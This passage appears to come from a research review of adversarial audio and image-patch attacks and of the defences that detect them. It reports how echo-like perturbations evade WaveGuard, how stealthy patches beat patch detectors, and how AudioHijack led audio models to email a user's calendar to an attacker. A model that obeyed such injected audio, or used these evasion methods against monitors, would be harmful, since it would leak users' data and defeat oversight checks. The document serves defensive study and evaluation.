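AudioHijack disguises its changes as echo, so the premise that perturbations are faint and fragile fits it less well than it fits added noise. When Chen and colleagues tested AudioHijack against WaveGuard in 2026, detection had an AUC below 0.6 with each of the four alterations they tried. They suggest that such alterations don't remove echo-like changes effectively. An echo is a delayed copy of the speech, so rounding or filtering that leaves the speech intact also leaves much of the echo.

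The test used a modified version of WaveGuard. The original compares the characters in two transcripts, but the models under attack answer questions instead of transcribing, so the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to possible outputs. They acknowledge that this signal is unstable, which may account for some of the failure. They also left out rebuilding the audio from mel bands, which is WaveGuard's strongest alteration against attackers who know about the defence.

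*ClearMask* (2025) adds echo-like changes to people's recordings to prevent voice cloning. The paper tried to strip out this protection with four of WaveGuard's alterations, including the mel method, but the cloned voices still failed speaker verification. Although this tested removal, not detection, it suggests that echo-like changes survive processing designed to remove faint noise.

Chen's group had more success detecting attacks by looking inside the model. AudioHijack directs an unusually large share of the model's attention to the altered recording and little to the user's request. A simple classifier trained on this difference caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the attacker deliberately reduced the attention drawn by the recording, the classifier caught only 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. The attacker gives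 up some effectiveness to avoid detection by software, whether or not a person could hear the change.

### Less conspicuous patches get past patch detectors

Many defences against patches look for the features that make patches conspicuous. SAC (Segment and Complete) trains a network to mark a patch's pixels, then removes them before the image reaches the main model. Jujutsu looks for small regions that dominate the classifier's decision, and Jedi looks for unusually detailed regions.

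In 2025, Dutta and Zhang tested these defences against their nearly invisible patch (IAP) and four kinds of patch that are easier to see. The figures are the patches' success rates after the defence had processed the image, with the most visible patches at the top.

| Patch | SAC | Jujutsu | Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Patch, unrestricted | 2.7% | 0.0% | 46.8% |
| LaVAN, unrestricted | 3.8% | 0.3% | 50.9% |
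| GDPA, blended in | 7.4% | 94.0% | 67.1% |
| Pixel changes limited to 16 steps | 11.6% | 95.1% | 68.2% |
| IAP | 100% | 99.8% | 78.6% |

The success rate rises down every column. A defence that penalises conspicuous patches therefore gives attackers another reason to hide them, the opposite of Dompteur's effect. The researchers built the patches before applying the defences, so IAP evaded the defences without being adapted to them. In about 70% of IAP images, the region that most influenced the classifier did not overlap the patch, which helps explain why Jujutsu failed to detect it.

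These results all come from digital images. A printed patch usually needs stronger contrasts to still work when photographed, which should make it easier to detect. The researchers report no test of printed IAP patches against the defences.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences using 94 patches meant to hide people from object detectors. It scored the detectors by average precision, where 100 is perfect detection. The patches lowered the average score to 31. SAC raised it to 61, and the best defence, NutNet, raised it to 77.

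Patches that look like natural pictures were harder to defend against. Zheng and colleagues found that this was mainly because they differed from the patches the defences had been trained on, rather than because of their amount of fine detail, which researchers had commonly blamed. Retraining existing defences on more varied patches improved average precision by about 15 points, but attacks designed with a defence in mind could still substantially bypass it.

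They also photographed 30 printed patches. The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of straight ahead, where average precision was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. Brighter light helped the defences and weakened the attacks.

Even conspicuous patches can escape a detector trained on different ones. Kumar and Agarwal trained simple classifiers to tell clean images from images with a patch. The best classifier was about 99% accurate on patches it had seen in training. When they trained on a single patch and tested on nine others, the best accuracy was 77% to 80%. They warn that the higher figure can give "a false sense of security".

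### Whether being noticeable is enough

Dompteur argues that an attack loses much of its malicious impact once people can hear it. This depends on someone being present, paying attention, recognising the noise as a threat and having time to prevent the result.

Earlier listening tests give little reason to expect listeners to recognise an attack. Many of the people who heard CommanderSong's clips blamed the loudspeaker for the noise. People hear bad audio every day and rarely suspect an attack. The noise needed to attack Dompteur at Φ = 12 would be much harder to ignore, but the listeners in Dompteur's tests rated sound quality and had no device to protect, so their ratings don't show whether they would have suspected an attack.

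Forcing attackers to be audible removes their advantage over someone who says the command aloud, but this helps only when somebody is close enough to hear. If nobody is near the device, the attacker doesn't need a perturbation. The designers point out that an attacker can always replace the recording with the spoken command, and that no defence can prevent this without also restricting ordinary users.

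Automated agents are a harder case because they may process audio without playing it, so even a loud perturbation can go unheard. Chen's group describe agents that fetch recordings from web pages and messages on their own, so a user may not know that the agent has processed any audio. The assistants that Shamsaie and Modarressi studied turn sound directly into a spoken reply in under a second, without a transcript that someone could check.

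Asking the user for confirmation can help even when the user doesn't hear the attack. One of Chen's tests used AudioHijack to try to make three models read the user's calendar and email the contents to the attacker. The attack succeeded 95% and 83% of the time on two of them but 59% on the third, Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, although it had not detected the attack. A user who is out of the room can also answer the request on returning, but would miss a suspicious noise.
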